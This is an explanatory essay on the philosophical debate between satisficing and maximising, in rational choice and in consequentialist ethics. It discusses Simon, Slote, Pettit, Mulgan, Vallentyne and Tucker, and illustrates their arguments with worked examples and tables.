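# Satisficing as an alternative to maximising: its motivation, its threshold, and the need for constraints

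## What do maximising and satisficing mean?

Satisficing means choosing something because it is good enough, without holding out for the best. The word blends "satisfy" and "suffice". The economist Herbert Simon introduced it in the mid-twentieth century to describe how people and organisations choose when they cannot compare every alternative. In 1984 the philosophers Michael Slote and Philip Pettit started a dispute over whether it is ethically and rationally permissible to settle for good enough when the best is readily available.

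Maximising holds that an act is permissible only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Its rival, satisficing, holds that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough, even when a better one is available. Maximising fits most naturally with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their outcomes alone. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, measures outcomes by everyone's well-being. Maximising is attractive because, as Byron puts it in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, once only consequences count, people seem to have every reason to bring about the best ones they can.

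### Simon's search rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his alternatives, can put a value on every possible outcome, can rank any two outcomes, and often knows the probabilities as well. Simon found no evidence that people carry out these computations in choices of any complexity. In chess, for example, eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences. When Simon looked for a clearly winning line in two such positions, rather than the best possible move, he had to examine fewer than a hundred sequences.

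Under his simple replacement rule, the agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, divided by what psychologists call the aspiration level. The agent then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If the alternatives come up one at a time, the agent takes the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level can also rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so a long search tends to end with a satisfactory alternative.

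The rule uses no probabilities, and its verdict depends entirely on which outcomes the agent rates as satisfactory. Byron imagines himself at a racetrack, choosing between no bet, $10 on a likely horse that would pay $50, and $10 on a long shot that would pay $250. He rates winning more than $100 as satisfactory, and also losing his $10, since he at least had a chance of winning big. He rates going home even and winning $50 as unsatisfactory. The rule picks the long shot, and it does not correct his ratings even though it is peculiar to prefer losing $10 to winning $50.

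Simon's main example is the sale of a house. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon answered that the seller may never face that choice, because offers often come in sequence and he has to accept or refuse each one before he sees the next. Also, if extra money matters less and less beyond a certain price, treating all prices above $15,000 as equal may be a fair approximation.

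An appendix to the paper shows that a seller can also choose the threshold to maximise the price he can expect. Each day he sets an acceptance price. If any offers exceed it, he takes the highest; otherwise he waits. Today's best acceptance price is the price he can expect if he waits and sets his prices optimally from tomorrow on. If he knows the probabilities of future offers, he can calculate it by working backwards from the last day. Suppose he is certain to get $14,000 on Wednesday, and on both Monday and Tuesday the highest offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000. On Tuesday he should take anything above $14,000. If he waits on Monday, he can therefore expect the average of $14,000, $16,000 and $20,000, which is about $16,700, so he should refuse $16,000 that day and hope for $20,000. His aim of getting the most for the house is the only reason $16,000 is good enough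 on Tuesday but too low on Monday.

Simon's rule is thus compatible with wanting the best, but this does not show that it is a form of maximising. To show that a stopping point is optimal, the agent would have to weigh the cost of searching further against the likely gain, and Simon's central point was that agents mostly do not know those costs. A seller who does not know the probabilities starts with a high price and adjusts it by feel as offers come in. Byron reports that defenders of maximising reply that their theory sets the ideal which such choices approximate. Some of them also build the limits on time, money and brainpower into the theory and ask for the best choice within those limits. Neither Simon nor his critics recommend taking the worse of two offers that are available at the same time.

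### Slote's claim

Slote held in 1984 that an agent may rationally settle for a lesser good because it is enough, even when the agent knows every alternative and how they rank, and the better one takes no extra time, money or thought. Simon's reasons for settling don't apply in such a case. In Byron's illustration, a man has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz, and prefers the Zinfandel here and now. On Slote's view, he may rationally open the Shiraz. But his preference presumably already sums up all his reasons, so it is hard to see what the Shiraz being satisfactory could add. Slote defended his view with a series of everyday examples, and Pettit disputed it.

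The claim can be about rationality, as in the wine example, or about morality. The moral version, satisficing consequentialism, still judges acts by their outcomes alone. Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, describes it as setting the threshold for permissible action below the best in at least some circumstances. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, says the theory is unpopular because it permits people to do less good than they could for no reason at all.

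### The terms, with an example

One example is enough to introduce the terms used in this dispute. A river has flooded the next town, and Nora has a free weekend. The numbers represent the total good in each outcome, counting everyone's well-being, including Nora's.

| What Nora does | Good of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Stays at home | 10 |
| Fills sandbags on Saturday morning | 50 |
| Fills sandbags all weekend | 80 |
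| Fills sandbags all weekend and gives three months' pay to the relief fund | 100 |

Maximising permits only the last of these. What satisficing permits depends on the threshold. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of good that counts as enough whatever the alternatives are. If it is 50, Nora may do anything except stay at home. A comparative threshold is set relative to the best available outcome. Vallentyne, in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006), mentions 80 per cent of the maximum as one possibility. Here that is 80, so working only on Saturday morning would not be enough. But if Nora had to be back at her job by Saturday noon, the best she could achieve would be 50. The comparative threshold would then drop to 40, and a morning's work would meet it, while the absolute threshold would remain at 50.

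Neither kind of threshold determines what is good, and Thomas Hurka says in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* that satisficing is formally independent of any view about this. For example, if the good includes knowledge, a satisficing view can require people to ensure that everyone has at least some threshold quantity of it. Hurka nevertheless finds one form of satisficing very attractive for subjective values but unattractive for objective or perfectionist ones, for which he thinks maximising is more natural.

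Both thresholds in Nora's case are floors, or levels one must reach, whereas a ceiling is a level one must not exceed. Satisficing as defined so far sets no ceiling on how much good Nora may do, so she may give away three months' pay if she wants to. Ceilings do occur in the literature, such as the "effort ceiling" that Slater discusses, which limits how much willpower a situation can require. That ceiling restricts what morality can require of Nora, but she may still try harder.

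An option, in the technical sense, is a moral permission to do less than the best. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler calls it a prerogative. With the absolute threshold at 50, Nora has an option to go home at Saturday lunchtime. If she stays all weekend, her act is supererogatory, meaning better than morality requires. A constraint prohibits treating someone in a certain way even when doing so would produce a better outcome. Nothing in the table requires a constraint yet.

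### The complaints against maximising

Much of the motivation for satisficing in ethics comes from objections to what maximising requires of people. Vallentyne makes three such objections, which are related, but one can hold without the others.

The most familiar objection to maximising, which philosophers call the demandingness objection, is that it demands too much sacrifice. Turri gives the standard example in *Satisficing*: if the best outcome requires you to give nearly everything you have to charity and live in penury, maximisers say that it would be wrong not to. Vallentyne accepts that any plausible moral theory sometimes requires a large sacrifice, such as forgoing a million dollars that you could steal without being caught. He objects that utilitarianism requires such sacrifices all the time. It implies that buying a restaurant meal or new clothes, or spending an evening watching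 television, is usually wrong, because the money or time would do more for somebody worse off.

Some consequentialists accept that morality is this demanding. Others say that we must also count the benefits each of us gets from the sacrifices morality requires of everyone else. Vallentyne answers that a net benefit to a person would not show that morality may require so much of them, though he admits that he assumes this without adequate argument.

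Maximising also restricts moral freedom, the range of acts among which morality leaves a person free to choose. A maximising theory permits only one act unless two or more outcomes tie for best. Vallentyne uses two odd theories to show that this problem is different from excessive sacrifice. Ethical egoism, which tells everyone to do whatever is best for themselves, requires no excessive sacrifice, but it leaves almost no choice because hardly any act is ever the best for the agent. A theory that permits an act only if it is among the worst 30 per cent for the agent offers plenty of choice but requires dreadful sacrifices.

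The remaining complaint is that maximising leaves no room for the supererogatory. If only the best act is permissible, no permissible act can be better than another, and a person who gives up everything for strangers has only done what she had to do. Vallentyne defines the term more narrowly than usual, adding that the act must involve significant sacrifice and be significantly better than some permissible alternative. He considers this the weakest objection to maximising. Byron points out that a consequentialist can give up the idea of supererogation, since it fits more naturally into theories built around duty. It is unclear what moral ground anyone could have for choosing a morally worse act over a better one.

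A maximiser can also ease these complaints without satisficing, by using a coarser scale of value. Suppose outcomes count only as good, neutral or bad, and all three of Nora's ways of helping count as good. They then tie for best, so she may choose any of them and need not give up three months' pay. But the weekend's work no longer counts as better than the morning's, so it is still not supererogatory. The coarse scale also leaves out a difference that matters a good deal to the people in the flooded town.

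The three complaints all rest on common-sense morality, so their weight depends on how far one trusts it. Vallentyne calls his own objections "merely presumptive at best".

Vallentyne's other main objection is that maximising can require us to wrong other people. Suppose Nora could also lock her neighbour in his garage for the weekend and take his truck, which he will not lend her. She could then move far more sandbags, for a total of 120 even after subtracting his fear and anger, so maximising would require her to do it. Vallentyne's own example is more extreme. It involves killing an innocent person against her will to make a million happy people slightly happier. He thinks such acts are wrong because persons are separate from one another and are not merely means for promoting value. He therefore accepts constraints, which he understands as rights that the protected person can waive, so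 Nora may take the truck if her neighbour agrees. He leaves open whether constraints give way when the alternative is a catastrophe.

Lowering the threshold does not protect the neighbour. Most maximisers hold that an act is permissible only if its outcome is the best available, and that an act with the best outcome is always permissible. Satisficing consequentialism gives up the first claim, which is the target of the complaints about sacrifice, freedom and supererogation. It keeps the second, which is the target of the complaint about harm. Vallentyne even makes it part of his definition of consequentialism that any act with more value than a permissible act is also permissible. The best outcome, worth 120, clears an absolute threshold of 50 and any comparative threshold. A satisficing theory therefore no longer requires Nora to lock her neighbour in the garage, but on any standard account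 of what makes outcomes good it still permits her to.

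## Does satisficing remove the problems of maximising?

Satisficing does not help Nora's neighbour, but it may still answer the complaints about sacrifice, freedom and supererogation. It may also help with two technical problems for maximising. Some choices have no best option, and in others a tiny chance of something enormously valuable outweighs every ordinary good.

### Demandingness

With an absolute threshold of 50, satisficing gives a sensible verdict on the flood. Nora must do a morning's work, but she may keep her three months' pay. This works only because the options that do more good there also require a greater sacrifice from her. The threshold applies only to the total good. Nora's losses lower that total only as much as the same losses to a stranger would, so the theory can't distinguish a way of reaching 50 that takes little from her from one that ruins her.

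In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, six strangers are drowning and you will die if you rescue any of them. Suppose the threshold is two thirds of the most good you can do. Counting only the strangers' lives, you have to save four of the six. (If your own death counts against the total, you have to save five.) This threshold requires you to save fewer people than maximising would, but you still have to die. It also lets you leave two people to drown whom you could have saved without any further sacrifice.

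The same encyclopedia entry points out that satisficing can also require too little, because you have no duty to improve a situation that is already good enough, even if you could do so just by pushing a button. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, illustrates this with a story called the Magic Game. Achilles is in a locked room with a computer that shows how many people live below the poverty line. When he types in a number, that many people escape poverty and the door opens. He sacrifices nothing, and every number takes the same effort to type. He types a fairly large number that is well short of the total, and explains that it was good enough. Mulgan finds the choice unacceptable and the explanation absurd.

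Mulgan considers whether a satisficer could set a threshold that requires Achilles to rescue everyone. If "enough" means enough for each person, Achilles can't leave anyone in poverty, but the rest of us would have no time for our own lives, since there is always someone badly off whom we could help. If it means enough good in total, the theory can be less demanding of us, but it also allows Achilles to leave people in poverty. The satisficer needs a number of rescues that is enough even when rescuing more people requires no sacrifice, but not too much to demand when every rescue requires one. Mulgan doesn't think there is such a number.

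A threshold set as a percentage of the best outcome has the same problem. In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Weber (2025) supposes that every €50 donated saves a life, so someone who could give €30,000 could save 600 people. A threshold of 80 per cent would require her to save 480, at a cost of €24,000, which is still very demanding. A threshold of 10 per cent would lower the cost to €3,000, but it would also allow someone who could save ten children by pushing one button to push another that saves only one.

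The good that an act does is not always proportional to the burden of doing it, which Weber calls the problem of incongruity. Suppose again that Nora must reach 50. If her morning's work gets her there, she need not send the text message that would bring in a pump crew and raise the total to 95. Now suppose the bridge is closed. She can reach 49 by filling sandbags on her own side of the river, or 51 by wading across at serious risk of drowning, with that risk already counted in the 51. The threshold requires her to wade. Lowering it to 49 would remove that requirement here, but the same problem would arise in a slightly different flood.

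Part of the appeal of "enough" may come from its use to describe effort rather than the good produced. Mulgan imagines two doctors in an overstretched emergency ward. Steady treats some patients and stops, exhausted, with many still waiting. Speedy treats twice as many and also stops, though she still feels fresh and a few patients still need urgent treatment. Speedy has done more good and left the ward in a better state, but only Steady's rest seems justified. When people say that a doctor has done enough for one day, they usually mean that she has worked hard enough. Weber and others therefore propose thresholds that take account of the burden on the agent, which a threshold defined by the amount of good can't do.

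Satisficing handles moral freedom and supererogation better than maximising does. Nora has three permissible options instead of one, and working the full weekend goes beyond what morality requires. But her freedom depends on her circumstances. Sometimes nothing an agent can do is good enough, so Weber formulates the theory to permit an act if its outcome is either good enough or the best available. If the flood is so bad that none of Nora's options reaches 50, she must do the best she can, as maximising requires. Satisficing can also make odd acts supererogatory. Once Nora has done the morning's work, sending the text message goes beyond what morality requires, even though she gives up nothing by sending it. Vallentyne's narrower definition, which requires a significant sacrifice, would exclude it.

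### Requirements and reasons

Case has a more general doubt, which would remain even if satisficers found a good place for the threshold. He distinguishes two views of what makes a moral theory demanding. On the requirements view, a theory is demanding if it requires burdensome acts. On the reasons view, which he prefers, a theory is demanding if it implies that we have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. An onerous law that everyone agrees is useless, but that nobody enforces or bothers to repeal, would be demanding on the requirements view. Case finds it strange to worry about the demands of morality without asking whether they have any more force than such a law.

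Satisficing and maximising rank Nora's options in the same order. If a better outcome always gives her more reason to act, then on both theories she has most reason to give away three months' pay. Satisficing differs only in permitting her to keep the money. Case concludes that satisficing is less demanding than maximising only given further, controversial assumptions. One such assumption is that moral reasons don't always override other reasons, but a maximiser could accept that too.

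Case's law shows that a requirement isn't troubling if nobody has any reason to comply with it, but not that reasons are just as troubling without a requirement. A doctor may have most reason, all things considered, to spend ten years at a remote clinic. Her friends may tell her so, but none of them has a right to demand that she go.

Weber takes the demandingness objection to be about what morality permits, not about what we have most reason to do overall. He connects moral permissibility with blame, holding that if Nora acts wrongly without an excuse, it is fitting for other people to resent her. A utilitarian can then hold that Nora has most reason to do what is best, but deserves no blame if she does enough.

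Case considers a reply of this kind. He imagines two theories that agree about the total strength of Sam's reasons for doing something, and disagree only about whether blame would be fitting if Sam didn't do it. Case suggests that if the theory that includes blame seems more demanding, this may be because blame is a burden, or because Sam's wish to avoid it gives him another reason to act. In that case the two theories don't agree about Sam's reasons. This answer is not decisive, because it assumes that blame can make a theory more demanding only by adding to Sam's burdens or reasons. Someone who thinks a demand is something other people may hold you to will reject that assumption.

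So a lower threshold can make morality less demanding in one ordinary sense, but only to a limited extent, since Nora still has most reason to give away her pay. A satisficer who denies this has to explain why she has no decisive reason to bring about a better outcome than one that is good enough, and the faults of maximising don't explain this.

### Choices with no best option

Maximising has a different kind of difficulty when every option is worse than some other. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a 1983 example from the philosopher John Pollock. Most fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, so whenever we drink it, waiting longer would have been better.

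Suppose that the owner will live forever, that he loses nothing by waiting, and that the wine is worth 1 on the first day, 2 on the second, and so on. Never drinking it is worth 0. Whichever day he picks, the next would be better, and drinking on any day is better than never drinking, so maximising permits none of his options. With an absolute threshold of 100, satisficing permits him to drink on day 100 or any later day.

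A comparative threshold, such as 80 per cent of the maximum, is less useful here because there is no maximum if the wine's value grows without limit. If the value climbs towards 100 without ever reaching it, there is still no best day to drink the wine, but the satisficer can set the threshold at 80 per cent of that limit and let the owner drink once the wine is worth 80.

With an absolute threshold, the owner has permissible options but no rule for when to stop waiting. On day 100 he may drink the wine, but he may also wait, since tomorrow's wine will be worth 101, which is also enough. The same reasoning applies on day 101 and every day after. If he always waits, he never drinks, which is the one result that is certainly not good enough. He could choose a whole plan, such as drinking on day 300, but when that day comes, waiting will again be both better and permissible, so he will need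 some further reason to keep to the plan. Simon's search rule avoids this problem because it requires the agent to take the first satisfactory alternative, which here means drinking on day 100. Satisficing as a view about permissible acts includes no such requirement.

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that choices without a best option are common, even if real people always have a best day to open the bottle because they die. His reason is that we can nearly always improve a plan by adding to it. For example, an office robot has to take a copy of a document to one of two offices, and the first is slightly better. Going to the second office and then recharging its battery is better than just going to the first, but going to the first and then recharging is better still, and the robot can add more useful errands indefinitely. Only a plan for the robot's whole existence would leave nothing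 to add, and Pollock thinks no realistic agent could make one. A plan that covered every combination of just 300 yes-or-no facts would have to deal with about 10⁹⁰ situations.

Pollock suggests combining all the plans that an agent has adopted into a master plan, and choosing whichever of the available master plans has the higher expected value. An agent can thus stop searching for the best plan and still choose a better plan over a worse one when it has both. This works for the robot, which has errands to run in the meantime, but it wouldn't help the owner of the wine if he kept replacing each plan with a plan to drink it a day later.

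*Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (Slote, 1985) describes a similar predicament. Someone may wish for any sum of money, but doesn't know how much good each extra amount would do her. It is hard to see how she could know that any particular sum was best, so Slote says that she has to satisfice, unless she may wish for her own greatest future well-being instead. There may be a best sum, but she can't identify it, which takes us back to Simon's reasons for satisficing.

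A maximiser could respond to these cases with a small amendment: do the best if there is a best, and otherwise do something good enough. This gives the owner of the wine something he may do, and it still requires Achilles to rescue everyone. A maximiser who accepts the amendment concedes that "good enough" sometimes has a role in deciding what is permissible, but only in choices where nobody could do the best. The dispute that Slote began is about choices in which the best is available.

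### Tiny chances of vast value

Many maximisers judge risky acts by their expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a fund can pay either for a treatment that is certain to produce 100 units of good, or for a project with a one-in-a-million chance of producing 1,000,000,000 units and otherwise no effect. The expected value of the project is 1,000,000,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 1,000 units. Maximising expected value therefore requires the fund to choose the project even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing, and many people find this hard to accept.

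A satisficing theory can apply its threshold to expected value as well. The verdict then depends on where the threshold is.

| Rule for the fund | Expected value needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 1,000 | Must choose the project |
| Absolute threshold of 500 | 500 | Must choose the project |
| Absolute threshold of 100 | 100 | May choose either |
| Comparative threshold of 80 per cent | 800 | Must choose the project |
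| Comparative threshold of 10 per cent | 100 | May choose either |

With a threshold of 500, the treatment's sure 100 isn't enough, so satisficing requires the gamble just as maximising does. An absolute threshold of 100 has an advantage over maximising, because the fund may choose the treatment however large the prize becomes. A comparative threshold lacks this advantage, because even at 10 per cent, doubling the prize raises the required value to 200 and the treatment no longer qualifies.

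The absolute threshold saves the fund from having to gamble only when one of its safe options is good enough. Satisficing also permits some gambles that maximising forbids. Suppose the treatment is certain to produce 900 units, and the project has a one-in-a-million chance of producing 500,000,000, for an expected value of 500. Maximising requires the treatment, but satisficing with a threshold of 500 permits the fund to give up the sure 900 for a project that will almost certainly fail.

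Applying the threshold to outcomes instead of expected value can require the fund to choose the project over the treatment. Suppose 500 units is good enough, and the fund must choose whatever gives it the best chance of reaching 500. The treatment produces 100 units, so it has no chance. The project has one chance in a million, so the fund must choose it. This would be true even if the prize were only 500 units, which would make the project's expected value 0.0005 units.

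Simon's original rule, which looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, would avoid the gamble if 100 units is satisfactory and zero is not. But it would also choose the treatment over a project with a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a billion units, because that project could still fail.

Maximisers can also resist such gambles, either by ignoring probabilities below a certain level or by limiting how much any outcome can count. With a limit of 10,000,000 units, for example, the expected value of the original project falls to 10, and the fund should choose the treatment. Both methods are controversial. A limit implies that once an outcome reaches it, helping more people adds nothing. But a maximiser who accepts either method can refuse the gamble without ever choosing an option that ranks below another.

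### What this means for the case for satisficing

Bradley (2006) says in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that satisficers must show that the move to satisficing is necessary to solve some problem. That may be too strict, since a theory could be worth having if it solved a problem more simply than its rivals. But someone who accepts satisficing only because maximising has faults should at least compare it with other theories that avoid those faults. For example, Scheffler's prerogative deals directly with the complaint about sacrifice by letting people give extra weight to their own interests. Mulgan notes that it gives Achilles no excuse, because pressing the button to rescue everyone would require no sacrifice from him, so the extra weight would have nothing to apply to.

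A problem with maximising also supports satisficing only in the cases where the problem arises. The owner of the wine has to settle for less than the best because no best option exists. That gives Achilles no reason to type in a smaller number. To defend Achilles's choice, a satisficer needs a reason that applies even when the best option exists, is known and requires no extra sacrifice.

Slote thought there was such a reason. He held that ordinary morality sometimes permits choosing the lesser of two goods for others, even when the agent could provide the greater without any sacrifice. He also thought that showing it can be rational to choose less than the best for oneself would support satisficing consequentialism.

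## Can it be rational to choose less when more costs nothing?

Slote made his case for rational moderation first in his 1984 exchange with Pettit and then in a book, *Common-Sense Morality and Consequentialism* (1985). In his Stanford lectures the same year, he expanded on his examples and answered Pettit. The lectures mostly set morality aside and concern people choosing only for themselves.

### Slote's examples

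The simplest example comes from economics. A man who is moving away sets the price of his house at a level he considers good, although he might get more by asking for more. He doesn't ask for more because his wants are modest. Slote stipulates that the man isn't worried about failing to sell, isn't saving himself effort, and isn't so rich that extra money would make no difference to him. The example is meant to show that it can be rational not to try for the best. Simon and other economists claimed no more than this.

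The next example is meant to show that someone can rationally turn down a better option that is freely available. It is mid-afternoon, you have had a good lunch, and you are neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator of free snacks is next to your desk, and you know you would enjoy one. You aren't on a diet, too busy, or afraid of spoiling your dinner. You don't take a snack because you are fine as you are. Slote thinks most of us sometimes do this and that it isn't irrational.

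With something as small as a snack, it is hard to tell whether you have given up anything good, so Slote turns to an example with higher stakes. A fairy-tale hero has one wish and asks for enough money to keep his family and himself comfortable for life. He admits that he would be better off with more, but he keeps to his request when the wish-granter asks if he is sure. Slote observes that fairy tales, though they moralise a great deal about human folly, don't generally present such a wish as foolish.

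Slote then alters the house example so that the seller, too, turns down something better. The seller's agent has a firm bid but thought the seller was out of town, so the buyer expects to wait three or four days for an answer. The seller is in fact at home. He could wait a few days to see if anyone bids more, with no risk of losing the first buyer, but he tells the agent to accept at once.

A formula in Schmidtz's *Rationality Within Reason* (1992) shows how Slote's seller differs from a maximiser who accounts for search costs. The maximiser multiplies the probability of finding something better by the gain from finding it, subtracts the cost of further search, and stops when the result is less than zero. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a bid that is $5,000 higher, and waiting costs nothing, then waiting is worth $500 on average and the maximiser waits. The seller stops because the bid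 he has is good enough, so he doesn't need to know the probability or the cost.

Slote argues that what someone wants can differ from what benefits them, so a seller who doesn't want extra money can still be giving up something good for him by turning it down. If wanting and benefiting were the same, self-sacrifice would be impossible, because anyone who chose to die for others would be getting what they most wanted and so doing what was best for themselves. In the same way, the hero can prefer moderate wealth while recognising that great wealth would be better for him.

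This also makes Slote's view less strange than it looked in Byron's wine example. The man with two bottles prefers the Zinfandel but opens the Shiraz, whereas the moderate people in the lectures choose what they prefer, even though something else would benefit them more.

### Pettit's reply

Pettit objected that the moderate person has a reason for choosing what he chooses, but no reason for choosing it in preference to what he turns down. If A is moderate wealth and B is great wealth, the argument runs as follows:

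1. The hero judges that B would be better for him than A.
2. He can say in favour of A that it is good enough.
3. But B is good enough too, so this is no reason to choose A rather than B.
4. The fact that B is better is a reason to choose B rather than A.
5. If he has no other reason to prefer A, his only reason for choosing between them favours B, so choosing A is irrational.

Slote agrees with Pettit that the hero might have another reason to ask for less, such as fear of offending the wish-granter or of being corrupted or bored by riches. Someone with such a reason is still seeking what is best for himself, on a broader view of what that includes. But Slote sees no reason to assume that everyone who asks for less has such a motive. He compares this assumption to psychological egoism, the theory that people always pursue their own good even when they seem to be sacrificing it. Few philosophers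 would now accept that theory without evidence, and he thinks we should be equally reluctant to assume that moderation always has a further motive.

Slote has two answers to the argument itself. The first is that we don't always need a reason to choose one option over another. He recalls reading that the British politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes trying to decide whether to take the left or the right staircase up to a party. Either choice would have been rational. But neither staircase was better, so nothing in Balfour's case corresponds to step 4. The hero does have a reason to choose B, and the question is whether he can disregard it.

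The second answer is that the hero does have a reason to prefer A, because B is much more than he needs or cares about. You give the same reason when you turn down a second dessert by saying "who needs it?" A committed maximiser won't find this reason compelling, but Slote points out that egoists don't find reasons to help others compelling either, and this hardly shows that those reasons are illusory.

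To isolate this reason, Slote imagines that you may take either one or two free copies of the morning paper. The second copy wouldn't benefit you, but it would do no harm, and no one else would go without. Many people would still take only one, because they have no use for two. In a related case, a nervous new hotel employee offers to exchange your newspaper for an identical copy, and you say that you're fine with the one you have. Lack of need can't explain this refusal, since you do want a paper. Slote concludes that the fact that your present situation is satisfactory can itself be a reason to stay in it. He thinks someone who turns down a snack acts on both reasons.

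Neither option is better for you in either newspaper case, so a critic could say that such reasons only break ties. Slote compares this with the position of the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who allowed equality to decide between acts that produce the same total happiness, but never to outweigh any loss of happiness. Slote finds this compromise unstable. He thinks that if equality matters in its own right, it should do more than break ties, and that the same is true of not needing something.

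That is a fair argument for giving lack of need some weight, but it leaves open how much. Very little weight could justify refusing a chocolate bar, but far more would be needed to justify turning down a lifetime of greater well-being. The newspapers offer no evidence that lack of need carries that much weight.

The second answer doesn't refute Pettit's principle either, because Slote gives the hero the reason to prefer A that step 5 says he needs, and doesn't show that the hero could have done without it. Another objection is that the hero seems weak-willed. The philosopher Donald Davidson described weakness of will as, roughly, intentionally doing one thing while believing that some other available action would be better. Slote replies that the hero believes only that great wealth would be the better *result* for him. He needn't believe that asking for it would be the better *action*, and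 he can claim to have done the best thing, given his reasons. This reply is also consistent with Pettit's principle, since on Slote's account the hero does what he thinks he has most reason to do.

### Suzy and Mary

Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing* (2017), argues that both sides in this dispute have failed to distinguish two ways of choosing a lesser good. His character Suzy may pass up a better option for one that is good enough, because the lesser option already gives her everything she wants. Tucker calls this radical satisficing. Mary wants as much good as she can get, but she sometimes takes less because of something else she cares about. For example, the better option might violate someone's rights. Tucker calls this motivated submaximising.

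Suppose a genie offers Mary and Suzy each a choice between a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being and one with 9,000,001, with no catch. Mary chooses the second. Suzy may choose the first, because all she ultimately wants is a life with at least 9,000,000 units. Tucker assumes that both women know exactly what their options are and how they rank, so neither chooses out of ignorance.

The word "ultimately" excludes people who give up something now to do better overall, which Slote later called instrumentally rational satisficing. A review of Byron's collection describes Kate, who declines a friend's chocolates after a good meal because she has had enough. She isn't a radical satisficer if her real reason is that she wants to get back to work or is watching her weight. Tucker also excludes people who have learned to value having enough for its own sake only because that habit makes their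 lives go better than constant striving would.

Tucker lists four familiar reasons for knowingly choosing less than the best. There may be no best option, as with the wine that improves forever. You may put the interests of people close to you, such as your family, ahead of a slightly larger benefit to everyone else. You may have to choose between two goods that can't be measured on a common scale. Or the best option may violate a constraint. Each could justify a choice like Mary's, but Tucker argues that none supports Suzy's. A prohibition on torture, for example, may be a reason to accept less well-being, but it isn't a reason to want only a certain amount of well-being for its own sake.

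The idea of "enough" probably doesn't explain anything in Mary's cases. Suppose the prohibition on lying justifies losing up to 10 units of good, and the prohibition on torture justifies losing up to 100. You may then give up 50 units to avoid torturing someone, but not to avoid telling a lie. The difference lies in the strength of the two prohibitions, even if we could also say that the remaining good is "enough" in the first case and not in the second.

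### Sorting the examples

Slote's examples are more convincing than Suzy's choice, but in each of them something other than a mere preference for enough could explain why choosing less seems rational.

| Example | What the person turns down | What else could justify the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a good price for a house | A possible higher offer | The striving involved in holding out for more |
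| Accepting the bid at once | A safe chance of a higher bid | Lack of need, or unwillingness to take advantage of the buyer's mistake |
| Leaving the snack | A small enjoyment | Lack of need, and contentment with things as they are |
| Wishing for moderate wealth | Great wealth | Lack of need, or a liking for a simple life |
| Taking one newspaper | Nothing of value | Lack of need |
| Keeping the same newspaper | Nothing of value | Contentment with things as they are |

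The seller who accepts at once is a less pure example than he seems. The buyer will wait only because he thinks the seller is away, and a decent person might not want to exploit that belief.

Slote declines to apply his view to the plainest case. If one buyer firmly offers $90,000 for the house and another firmly offers $80,000, he says the moderate person needn't refuse the higher sum. Holding out for more can be a kind of "grubbing", but taking the better of two firm offers isn't. He adds that in ordinary life it is never clear that you won't need another $10,000. So lack of need excuses the hero only because the fairy tale guarantees he will always have enough.

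The snack example may owe some of its appeal to assumptions about what is good for people. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, points out that a formal principle can be plausible for one set of values and not for another. Nietzsche wanted society to maximise the excellence of its few most excellent members, which is at least intelligible, but maximising the happiness of the happiest has no appeal. Hurka thinks Slote's snack illustrates how attractive an absolute threshold is when values are subjective. If your good consists largely in being satisfied, and you are satisfied already, another chocolate bar may add very little to it, which would explain why the example is persuasive.

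Tucker says that the examples, as they stand, show only that one of his two kinds of choice can be appropriate. He also thinks that Slote's account of the examples in his later book, *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), is much closer to Mary's kind. Slote's moderate agent has a standing reason to choose the best and does so unless something weighs against it. The fact that she doesn't need the best weighs against choosing it.

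Slote could reply that lack of need differs from a right or a family tie, because "I don't need any more" means nearly the same as "I have enough". So on his view, unlike in the torture case, the idea of enough does explain the choice. That seems right, and it puts him somewhere between Suzy and Mary. But he used the newspapers to show that lack of need is a reason independent of anyone's well-being. If it is, his moderate people have a reason to weigh against the greater good, and the examples don't show that a person could rationally choose less without one.

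We can test the radical claim by removing these other reasons. Suppose the wish-granter offers the hero two lives with the same money, work and friends, except that he would sleep slightly better in one. Both lives are good enough. If he chose the one with worse sleep and explained that it was enough, we would be baffled. Better sleep isn't a luxury that a modest person might do without, and getting it would take no effort and wouldn't complicate his life. Tucker suspects that examples like Slote's could be modified to support radical satisficing, but he doesn't give a modified example.

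### Is moderation a virtue?

In his second lecture, Slote accepts that it isn't irrational to always seek the best for yourself, but he thinks it is an unattractive habit. Someone who tries to get the most out of every situation has to compare many possibilities, so he is less spontaneous. He also seems needy and grasping, while someone who accepts what is good enough shows a kind of self-sufficiency. Slote concludes that moderation is a virtue, though perhaps a minor one.

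These are criticisms of a general habit, and they carry less weight when someone already has two options and knows which is better. Taking the better one requires no planning, and it needn't look desperate. Slote's remark about the $90,000 offer suggests that he would agree. It is also unclear whether moderation has much to do with satisficing. Byron reports Schmidtz's objection that the opposite of a moderate person is an immoderate one, not a maximiser. A satisficer might find three dozen cookies a satisfactory serving, and a maximiser who is short of time might end up with two cookies. Slote partly anticipates this objection by stipulating that the moderate person has a reasonable sense of what is enough, but then his moderation comes more from that sense than from his willingness to stop at "enough".

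Byron raises the further difficulty that someone who thinks rationality is just the effective pursuit of your ends won't accept that a choice is rational because it is virtuous. Such a critic will ask, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" The appeal to virtue will persuade only people who already think that being rational partly means having good character.

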